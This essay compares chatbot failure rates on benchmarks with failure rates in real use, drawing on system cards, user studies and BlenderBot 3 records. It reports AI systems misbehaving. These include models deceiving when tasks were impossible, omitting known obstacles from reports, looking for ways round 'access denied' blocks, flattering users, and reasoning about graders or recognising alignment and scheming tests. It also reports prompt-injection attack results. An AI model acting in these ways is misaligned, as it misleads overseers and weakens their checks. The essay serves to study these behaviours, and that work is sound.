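Failure rates on test prompts and forecasts for real traffic sometimes move in opposite directions by amounts small enough to miss. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate on hard prompts about sexual content fell from 5.6% to 5.2%, while OpenAI's forecast for real traffic rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. That rise was one of only two changes in its forecasts for disallowed content that OpenAI considered unlikely to be noise.

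Fixed tests can also show about how much a failure rate changes from one model to the next. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI used a fixed set of messages to measure sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. GPT-5's faster version scored 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The test messages resembled those real users send, which probably made the estimate more accurate.

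### The fairness score that OpenAI divides by ten

OpenAI usually warns readers that its tests are harder than everyday use, and for one test, the first-person fairness evaluation, it also adjusts the score. This evaluation tests for harmful stereotypes in how a chatbot treats its own user. The user gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then asks for something ordinary, such as a fairytale. Another model, GPT-4o, rates the differences between the answers for harmful stereotypes.

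OpenAI's test for biased answers has more than 600 prompts, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had given biased answers to them at a high rate. OpenAI says it intentionally made the prompts ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it expects its models to be "about ten times less biased" in typical use. It divides the test results by ten before publishing them, so GPT-5.1 Thinking's result of 0.128 is reported as 0.0128, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's 0.0997 as 0.00997.

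Dividing both scores by ten doesn't affect the comparison between the two models. But the published figure looks like an everyday rate, and it is one only if the prompts remain exactly ten times as hard for every new model. That is unlikely, because they were hard for GPT-4o-mini in particular. A later model might have lost that model's habits and picked up others that the prompts don't reveal. The deception table shows how quickly such a ratio can change. On prompts typical of traffic that had elicited deception before, GPT-5.1's rate was 1.5 times its rate in traffic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.4 times.

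In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI still divides the score by ten, but it says only that it expects its models to be "less biased" in typical use, without stating the factor of ten. Measuring the bias rate on a random sample of real conversations would give a sounder estimate and make the divided score unnecessary.

### Answers that users had flagged

OpenAI has also changed the prompts it uses to test factual accuracy. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, it used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a language model with web access graded the answers for errors. People who checked the grader's work for GPT-5 agreed with it on 75% of the claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. With web browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law and personal finance.

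The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra instead use conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI expects error rates on these to be much higher than in production. A reader comparing the new figures with GPT-5.2's might mistake the switch to harder questions for a large drop in accuracy.

Flagged conversations can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a chatbot makes random slips in 2% of its answers, and users flag 200 of them. If the company asks the same chatbot those 200 questions again, the chatbot will slip on about four and seem to have corrected 98% of its errors, though it hasn't changed. Errors with a lasting cause, such as a false claim that the model learned in training, will mostly come back. A fair comparison uses fresh answers from both the old model and the new one. OpenAI compares models on these conversations, and reports that GPT-6 Astra makes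 substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The set also depends on which errors users notice. Someone who asks about their home town will spot a wrong population figure, while someone who has never read the law reports may accept an invented court case. Unnoticed errors don't get flagged, and they may do more harm because people act on them.

### Why some tests are too favourable

A company's own tests can also understate failure, especially for attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in an email or other material it will read. The GPT-5.2 card reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking each resisted 99.6% of attacks hidden in function calls, the exchanges between a model and other software. OpenAI warns that such results overstate robustness because it can test only the attacks it knows about.

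Seven months later, the GPT-5.6 card showed how large the overstatement could be. OpenAI had written stronger attacks for function calls and web search, in largely the same format as before. GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 42.3% of them and GPT-5.2 Thinking 56.8%, so their failure rates rose from 0.4% on the earlier test to 58% and 43%. Stronger attacks may not be the only reason, because the newer test also covers web search. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired this test as well, because recent models had saturated it.

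Benchmark failure rates also differ from those in everyday use when a model has trained on material similar to the test. The prompt-injection tests in the GPT-5.2 card came from the same body of data OpenAI used for training. Even if the company held back the particular test items, the model had trained on similar ones. OpenAI says the results therefore don't represent how the model would handle new attacks.

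The effect can also appear when a company trains a model to fix a known fault. To make GPT-5 more honest, OpenAI gave it tasks with missing inputs, broken tools or impossible coding requirements, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. OpenAI then tested it on the same kinds of task. The deception rate fell from 87% for its predecessor, o3, to 9% for GPT-5 when an image was missing, from 61% to 11% when the browsing tool was broken, and from 47% to 17% in coding. In conversations representative of production traffic, the rate fell by just over half, from 4.8% to 2.1%, so the tests closest to the training exaggerated the improvement.

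OpenAI has taken some precautions against this. Half the prompts in its newer jailbreak test come from an attacker program that it did not use to produce training data. It also built several tests after GPT-6 Astra had finished training. In one, a second model blocks an action Astra tries to take, and OpenAI recorded no attempts to get round the block. In another, the model meets an obstacle during office work, such as an "access denied" message. Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64%. A company that reused only its old tests could have missed this behaviour.

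Testers' own scenarios may be easier than those other people write. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) uses simulated attacks to test a set of filters designed to protect government chatbots. The filters detected 71.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a published benchmark, and 76.7% in Patil's own comparable scenarios. For JailbreakBench, another published benchmark, the figures were 47.0% and 70.0%. This is one simulation by one author, but OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity requests show a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 Thinking broke policy on 3.4% of prompts from production traffic and 0.7% of synthetic ones, and the two previous models also did worse on the production prompts.

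A steady score may therefore hide a decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes two models that scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that such tests become more misleading over time while the challenge grows, so similar scores mean that developers are falling behind. The scores alone can't show whether this is true, but the prompt-injection results show that a model can keep a near-perfect score on an old test while failing about half the time on a stronger one.

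### Why companies still use hard tests

Testers need far fewer prompts to tell a good model from a better one when the prompts are hard. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate. If the rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05% in random traffic, a tester needs about 47,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. If the rate on hard prompts falls from 10% to 5%, about 430 prompts per model are enough. On the hard mental health prompts in the GPT-5.2 card, the failure rate fell from 31.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 8.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a difference that even a fairly small test can establish. That result doesn't show whether ordinary users saw an improvement of the same size.

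Hard tests also expose severe failures that a small random sample would probably miss. OpenAI forecast harassment violations in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, only about 8% of random samples of 1,000 replies would contain one or more. Some dangerous conversations are probably rarer still, such as those in which a user's plan to hurt someone becomes clear only across many messages, and OpenAI writes tests that imitate them. Its tests for users under 18 also focus on difficult and unusual cases, and it warns against reading their results as frequencies.

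This defence is convincing as long as the company uses the results to find faults and compare models. It gets weaker as a test ages, because fewer of the remaining failures are real. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reports that it manually checked the failures on an image test about self-harm and found false alarms by the grader. It also attributed part of an apparent decline in jailbreak resistance to grading errors. HealthBench, a public set of 5,000 health conversations, was little more than a year old when OpenAI judged that it was approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models. Above that level, score differences no longer mean much. The company now recommends a newer version based on clinicians' work. Replacing such a test lets developers see differences between models again, but to compare new scores with old ones, they must also run the earlier models on the new test.

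## Experiments that change one condition of the test

A company's test differs from everyday use in many ways, so comparing their failure rates can't by itself show which difference is responsible for a gap. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one condition and holding the others as steady as possible. They have compared the same models with and without the product built around them, with and without a real person in the conversation, and with a task given all at once or in pieces. They have also measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use, but know less about how this affects the models' behaviour.

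### The same prompts through the API and the chatbot

Researchers usually test a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets their software send prompts directly to it. Most of the public uses a website or an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts by both routes to two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini.

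The prompts came from nine published benchmarks. Six test general ability, and for these the researchers used 858 questions to stand in for the full 28,659. The other three measure social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy. Between March and May 2026, the researchers submitted each question five times by each route, sending the prompts by both routes within seconds of each other. They opened a new chat for every question and switched off memory, personalisation and tools such as web search. Gemini's search could not be switched off, so they told the model not to use it. They graded all the answers in the same way.

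All seven systems were less accurate through the chatbot interface than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Because these systems seldom fail on most of the questions, a drop of a few points can be a large proportional increase in failures. Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode failed on 9.6% of questions through the API and 13.9% through the interface, a 45% increase. The table gives failure rates on six of the benchmarks, averaged over the seven systems. A failure is any answer not marked correct, including "I don't know" in the knowledge test.

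| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures through the API | Failures through the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what an ambiguous word refers to | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 50.1% | 54.0% |
| AITA | Sycophancy | 20.9% | 32.8% |

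The largest gap was in sycophancy. This test uses posts in which people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post is paired with one that reverses the moral situation, and the model fails if it sides with the writer in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 27.4% of pairs through the API and 55.8% through the interface.

Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference between the API and the interface, and performance was better through the API in 40 of those. In the other two, GPT 5.3 Instant did better through the interface, where it gave fewer biased answers (6.1% against 8.5%) and was better at choosing the most likely continuation of a short description. As a result, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant on the bias test through the API but worse through the interface.

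Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the interface's behaviour by changing the API's settings. For five of the systems, they added standing instructions that circulate publicly as the companies' own. The answers became less consistent from one run to the next, as they were in the interface, but the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness of the word choice had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of the eight sweeps.

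The cause of the gap is therefore unknown. The companies may serve a slightly different version of the model in their apps, which the researchers had no way to check. If so, the experiment compared two models as well as two routes. This possibility makes the gap harder to explain, but it matters little to app users, who get the app's version either way.

Two features of the design limit how far the result applies to everyday use. People normally have web search switched on, which may give them better answers to factual questions than either route gave in the experiment. The nine benchmarks also contain no requests for forbidden content, which a product's filters are meant to stop. So OpenAI's warning that tests without those filters overstate how often harmful answers occur can be correct even though the finished product makes more mistakes in arithmetic.

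### Real people between the question and the answer

A benchmark question contains everything needed to answer it, but a person asking a chatbot about a headache has to decide which details matter, type them in and then judge the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine*, measured how much accuracy is lost in these steps.

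Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, respectively. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers.

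Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

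The transcripts show two places where information was lost. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate when given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, which the user later supplied in only seven. Many people then left the right suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

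Some of the errors were clearly the model's. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The chatbot's failure rate in this study was about 31% if failure means never mentioning a relevant condition, but above 65% if it means that the user didn't name one in the end. A developer who wants to know what the model can do might prefer the first figure, while a health service that plans to send patients to a chatbot needs the second. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favors long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

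The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same medical conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario.

Participants in the study were paid to imagine an illness, so they had neither the symptoms nor the worry that might have made them more careful. The data date from August to October 2024, and the models are far behind current ones. A newer model may ask better follow-up questions and explain its advice more clearly, which would narrow the gap. More medical knowledge alone would not help much, since these models already named a relevant condition nearly every time they had the full details of the case.

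### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

Few developers can recruit a thousand people for every new model, so many have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this. Their simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. Scenarios that were hard for people were not reliably hard for the simulated patients, so developers could not have used the simulation to find where users would struggle.

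More recently, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used 165 customer service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a chatbot changes flight bookings or handles returns for a shop. They kept the chatbot, GPT-5.2, the same and changed only whether the customer was played by one of 451 recruited people or one of 31 language models. The chatbot failed 36.4% of the tasks with people and as few as 22.2% with simulated customers.

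The researchers call simulation an "easy mode". Simulated customers give their order numbers and other details at the start, stay polite, and rarely complain when the chatbot makes a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's. But a simulator can also make the chatbot look worse than it is. The chatbot succeeded less often with all four models that developers had trained to imitate users than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty following their role instructions.

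The same experiment points to a problem with τ-bench's grader, which automatically checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. Users judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to have been successful, and 33% of those that passed to have been unsuccessful or only partly successful. Since 63.6% of conversations passed the check, users and the grader disagreed about nearly half of them. These disagreements largely cancel out, so the overall failure rates would still be fairly close, at about 32% by the users' judgement and 36% by the automatic check.

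*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on the shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the chatbot. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers sorted tasks by how often the chatbot had succeeded in five simulated runs, and chose three tasks at each of the six levels. On tasks it had failed all five times, the chatbot succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

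Chance probably explains part of this pattern. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the bottom group were easier than they looked. The results are also less alarming when averaged across the six levels. The simulated success rate was 50% by design, and the rate with American participants was 45.2%.

The study's most useful result is that the chatbot's success rate differed between groups of users, which a simulator that writes like one type of customer can't show. The chatbot succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was larger among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 of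 the Black speakers were in that age group.

Making simulated users sound more human doesn't necessarily bring test results closer to those with real people. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several ways of giving a simulator a realistic personality, using conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues as the standard. When GPT 5.4 Mini played the customer with no added personality, the chatbot's success rate differed from the rate with people by 9 percentage points. One method, PPol, produced customers that a judge model found much harder to tell from people, but the difference grew to 22 points. A personality can change how much the customer cooperates as well as how they write.

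Kantharuban and Mueller also checked whether simulated users met the same failures as real ones. They took pairs of conversations about the same task, with the chatbot at fault in both, and compared the type of error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best method scored 0.24. A score of 1 isn't realistic, because even two real people with the same task wouldn't always meet the same error. But 0.24 is low enough that a developer shouldn't rely on simulated users to find out what will go wrong, even where the simulations give roughly the right success rate.

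### One task spread over several messages

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems. The models received complete instructions in a single message or the same instructions in pieces, one per message, from a simulated user. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces.

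This fall is relative, so a model that completed 90% of tasks from full instructions would complete about 55%, and its failure rate would rise from 10% to about 45%. Over repeated conversations, the models' best results fell somewhat, while the spread between their best and worst results grew a great deal. The models could often still do the task, but did it much less dependably. When a model went wrong early in a conversation, it tended not to recover.

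The models' own earlier replies help explain this. A model that answers before it has all the details must guess some of them, and its guess then stays in the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) removed the model's previous replies from multi-turn maths problems and looked at cases where it then reached the right answer. With those replies left in, the model had in some cases invented a detail in one reply and built on it in the next. In others, it had carried over faulty reasoning and concluded that the problem was impossible.

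When Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports losses in all five models it covers. The losses were large for database queries, while results in coding and maths varied greatly between models. The models that did best with complete instructions did not necessarily lose the least, so a single-message benchmark may not identify the best model for a long exchange.

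Splitting up a task also changes its wording, which could itself cause errors. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, separated the two effects. They took 750 questions that require several facts to answer, and tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, in three conditions:

- The model receives the original question.
- The model receives the reworded pieces as a list in one message.
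- The model receives the reworded pieces one at a time.

The difference between the first two conditions shows the effect of rewording, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of the conversation. Without access to documents, the largest model from each of the four developers kept 94.3% of its score when it received the list, a loss of about 6% from rewording. The ten models scored 17% lower on average when they received the pieces one at a time than when they received the original question. When the models could search a collection of documents, the average loss was 11.7%, and for some search methods much of it came from the rewording, because the reworded clues made worse search queries.

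These losses are much smaller than the 39% that Laban and colleagues found, but the two experiments used different tasks, and Handa and Azad's scoring was generous. They gave each conversation the score of its best answer and ended it as soon as the model was exactly right. The model therefore had several chances to answer in a conversation, but only one when it was given the full question at once. A user who accepts the first answer would see a larger loss than Handa and Azad measured.

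Developers can reduce this loss. Handa and Azad found that repeating the earlier details in each new message almost removed it for some search methods. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. On the database task, when the instructions came in pieces, five models scored between 25 and 40 out of 100 before the training and between 51 and 82 after it. All but the smallest model performed as well as before on single messages. A failure rate measured on older models may therefore be a poor guide to how newer ones handle long conversations.

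The effect in everyday use is harder to estimate. Laban and colleagues cite studies of real conversation logs that confirm people often leave out details. But the simulated users in these experiments give one piece of information at a time whatever the model does, while real users may notice a misunderstanding and correct it, or give up and start a new chat. The simulated conversations are also short and have a right answer, unlike the long personal exchanges that made Microsoft's Bing chatbot notorious.

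### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways, comparing about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations with transcripts from the kind of tests companies run before a release.

The first measure is whether the model can recognise a test when asked. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and classified it as a test or real use. The second is whether the model, while doing the task, wrote in its chain of thought that it was being evaluated for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. The third, which the researchers call metagaming, is broader and counts any reasoning about how someone oversees or grades the model's work. Copies of GPT-5.2 also monitored the chains of thought for the second and third measures.

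| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (a school mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

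The detector recognised between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts across all the tests, including two of OpenAI's own that the table omits. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file named solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations often involved homework or users informally testing the model.

This measure shows what the model can recognise, which may be more than it does recognise while working. The detector was given the whole transcript and a direct question, which a model in the middle of a task does not have. Statements in the chain of thought can instead understate what the model recognises, since it can take account of something without writing it down.

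The 26.8% for scheming tests pools 15 tests of very different sizes. One of them, "Sabotage safety eval", supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the model mentioned being tested in 43.7% of those. In the other 14 tests together, it did so in only about 2%. The rate of metagaming was 96.5% in the sabotage test and about 11% in the rest. A company that chose a different mix of tests would report a very different level of awareness for the same model.

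The measured rate also depends on the monitor. The monitor in this experiment flagged statements about being evaluated in 18 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies in production, whereas OpenAI found about 10 with a different monitor. With that different monitor, the rate fell to about 2 for GPT-5.4. The newer model could be recognising fewer tests, but it could equally be mentioning them less often.

Awareness of being tested affects the failure rate only if it changes what the model does. Williams and colleagues had monitors read each transcript and rate how far metagaming and statements about alignment tests had influenced the model's decisions. For metagaming, on a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real conversations. For statements about alignment tests, on a scale from 0 to 4, it was 1.14 in scheming tests, 0.05 in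 reward-hacking tests and close to zero in real conversations. Much of the difference reflects how rarely such reasoning occurs in real conversations, because the averages include transcripts that contain none.

The ratings are evidence that awareness influences behaviour in some tests, but they are a monitor's interpretation of the model's written reasoning. They don't show what the model would have done if it had not recognised the test. To find that out, researchers would have to run the same task with and without the signs of a test and compare the failure rates.

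The ratings also don't show whether the failure rate rises or falls when a model recognises a test, and the same model could fail less on one test and more on another. A model that recognises a test of honesty may be more honest than usual, so the test would understate its failure rate. In a coding test, a model that thinks about the grader may look for a way to pass without doing the work, so the test would show more cheating than users see.

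How far a test underestimates the failure rate depends on which of the three measures is closest to the truth. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks it takes to be real and 0.5% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises the test in 27% of runs, the measured failure rate will be about 1.6%, a modest underestimate. If it recognises the test every time but rarely writes this down, the measured rate will be 0.5%, a quarter of the true rate.

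One remedy is to make the test look like real use. Williams and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 the openings of past ChatGPT conversations and let it write the next reply. On all three measures, awareness in these replays was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real traffic, and the detector classified 5.1% of the replays as tests. Replays avoid most of the signs that reveal a test, but they contain few of the extreme situations that scheming tests set up. Models may recognise those situations partly because they are rare in real conversations.

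### Which conditions matter most

Putting a real person between the problem and the model had the largest effect in these experiments. In the medical study, it raised the share of cases in which no relevant condition was identified from about 5% to more than 65%. Giving a task in pieces had the next largest effect, with relative performance losses of 33% to 39% in the tests by Laban's team, though Handa and Azad found much smaller losses. Replacing simulated customers with people raised the failure rate by up to 14 percentage points, and moving from the API to the chatbot interface raised it by 3.4 points on average. Evaluation awareness can't be ranked yet, because the measurements on GPT-5.2 don't show how much it changes the failure rate.

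The order of these effects is provisional because each experiment used different tasks and models. The medical study used 2024 models and users with no medical training. Performance would probably drop far less when people ask a current model to shorten an email, since they can see whether it has done so. The smallest average effect also includes some large ones, such as the 28-point rise in sycophancy for Claude Haiku 4.5.

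Adding the effects together to predict an everyday failure rate would give absurd results. For a model that names a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when it has the full scenario, the drops would be 60 points with real users, 37 points from a 39% relative loss, and 3.4 points from the interface. They total about 100 points, which would put the model's predicted success rate below zero.

The sum is wrong partly because it counts the same failures more than once. Participants in the medical study left out symptoms and mentioned some of them later, and the multi-turn experiments imitate this behavior. Some of the loss with real users is therefore probably the same loss those experiments measure when a chatbot receives information in pieces. The experiments also measure different things. Bean and colleagues scored what the user finally wrote down, Wang and colleagues scored single replies,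 and Handa and Azad gave partial credit for the best reply in a conversation.

One condition can also change the effect of another. Memory might help a user who forgets to mention something, or it might preserve an old mistake. If a model asks good questions, its performance would drop less both with real people and in long conversations, so one improvement could shrink two of the gaps. To measure these interactions, researchers would need to vary two conditions in the same experiment. For example, they could give the same medical scenarios to people and to simulated patients, and have half of each group send everything in one message while the other half adds details gradually.

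## Records of deployed chatbots

Measuring a chatbot's everyday failure rate requires counting failures in real conversations after its release. Companies rarely publish these counts, and even more rarely separate people who were simply chatting from people who were trying to cause trouble. Meta did both for BlenderBot 3, which it released in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The model is now obsolete, but its record shows unusually clearly how a few difficult conversations can produce most of the failures.

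### The BlenderBot 3 demo

BlenderBot 3 was a research chatbot for open-ended conversation. It could search the internet and remember what a user had told it. A safety classifier labeled each reply as safe or unsafe and replaced the unsafe ones with a stock response. Only adults in the United States could use the demo, and they had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose.

Meta's BlenderBot 3 made offensive statements almost at once. Meyer (2022), in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*, described it repeating anti-Semitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. Meta defended the demo in an update to its launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (Meta AI, 2022). By then, the company had collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's replies as inappropriate. A quarter of participants had given any feedback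 at all.

A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) published a fuller analysis, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, which studied 227,637 conversations from the demo's first three and a half months. They had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample and used the majority rating. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise.

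| | Standard | Adversarial | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 | 227,637 |
| Share of the chatbot's replies | 71% | 29% | 100% |
| Replies that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% | 0.101% |
| Replies that raters judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Replies that raters judged bad for any reason | 14.5% | 22.8% | 16.9% |

The overall rate of 1.1% is the weighted average of the rates for the two groups. Out of every 10,000 replies, about 7,100 were in standard conversations, where the raters' figures imply 42 inappropriate replies. The other 2,900 were in adversarial conversations and included about 69 inappropriate ones. Adversarial conversations therefore held 29% of the chatbot's replies but about 62% of its inappropriate replies. (The paper's text gives the adversarial rate as 2.2% in one place, which would make the share 60%.)

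The rates are much higher when counted by conversation. Adversarial conversations averaged about 13 chatbot replies, and therefore 0.32 inappropriate ones, so up to a third of these conversations may have included at least one inappropriate reply. For standard conversations, the upper limit is about 7%.

The raters judged only about 6,200 of the replies that users had left unmarked, so the inappropriate rate for that group is based on roughly 70 bad replies. That is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between the groups, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 6.5, around the estimate of four.

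The gap is also much smaller for other kinds of failure. Raters judged replies to be bad, for any reason, only 1.6 times as often in adversarial conversations as in standard ones. Most bad replies made no sense or ignored what the user had just written, and chatbots of that generation gave such replies even when unprovoked. BlenderBot 3 would seldom have offended a polite user, but about one in seven of its replies would have been poor.

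### What the users' flags missed

Raters found eleven times as many inappropriate replies as users had flagged. Users flagged almost the same share of replies in standard and adversarial conversations, although raters found four times as many inappropriate replies in the adversarial ones. There was one flag for every six inappropriate replies in standard conversations and one for every 23 in adversarial conversations. If Meta had relied on flags alone, it would have concluded that adversarial users received no more inappropriate replies than other users.

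Many of the flags were also doubtful. The crowdworkers reviewed all 2,272 replies that users had flagged as inappropriate and judged 45.8% of them to be good. Excluding those, users had correctly flagged at most about 5% of the inappropriate replies.

Only 31% of users gave any feedback, and 81% of conversations contained none. Adversarial users were also less likely to mark replies as good, off-topic or nonsensical, so they seem to have used the feedback buttons less in general. They also have little reason to complain about a slur they were trying to get the chatbot to say.

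The raters can also be wrong. A reply that looks harmless to three strangers can still hurt the person who receives it, so some of the flags they rejected may have been fair. But such mistakes can't explain the similar rates in the two groups, because raters rejected 44% of the flags in standard conversations and 50% in adversarial ones.

Flags can still help compare two versions of a chatbot, as long as the same kinds of people use both. Meta trained an updated model, BlenderBot 3x, on the demo conversations. On a sample of conversations that had been safe so far, raters judged 0.4% of its replies inappropriate, compared with 1.3% for the original model. Flags from the public also fell, from 0.15% to 0.07%. However, the public comparison covered only 957 conversations, which at those rates would have produced perhaps a dozen flags in all.

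### How much depends on the sorting

The difference between standard and adversarial conversations could come partly from how Xu and colleagues separated them, a split they call "relatively arbitrary". They used a classifier that detects offensive language, not intentions. One flagged message was enough to label any conversation of fewer than 20 messages adversarial, so a sincere question about a racist relative could have that effect. A conversation with an attacker who avoided offensive language would have counted as standard.

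Random mistakes of this kind make the groups more alike and so hide part of the real difference. More seriously, the researchers counted flagged messages across the whole conversation, apparently including the chatbot's own. If an unprovoked lapse by the chatbot can move a conversation into the adversarial group, that group will contain more lapses by definition.

The demo's design limits this circularity. The classifier replaced replies it considered unsafe before users saw them, so the inappropriate replies that users did see were ones it had missed. Those replies could not have triggered the flags themselves, at least if the researchers used the classifier's original verdicts. But if the classifier caught one bad draft in a conversation, it may well have missed another.

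The paper's appendix repeats the analysis with stricter limits on how many flagged messages a standard conversation may contain. The last column below can be calculated from the other figures.

| A conversation counts as adversarial if flagged messages exceed | Share of all replies in adversarial conversations | Inappropriate replies, standard | Inappropriate replies, adversarial | Share of inappropriate replies in adversarial conversations |
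|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 0.59% | 2.4% | 62% |
| 2% | 53% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 88% |
| 1% | 63% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 91% |

The gap appears at every threshold, and the ratio grows from four to about six. But the share of failures in adversarial conversations rises from 62% to about 90% because the label covers more conversations, so it would be too strong to say that adversarial users caused 62% of the failures. At the 1% threshold, a single flag is enough to label any conversation of under 100 messages adversarial, so the sorting partly separates long conversations from short ones. Adversarial conversations averaged 31 messages at that threshold, and standard ones fewer than 16.

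A cleaner test would sort conversations only by what the user had written before each reply, and have people rather than the classifier judge the user's intent. The raters partly did this by judging users' messages. They found 23% of these messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 4.8% in standard ones, so users did behave differently in the two groups, though both groups contained a mix of behaviour.

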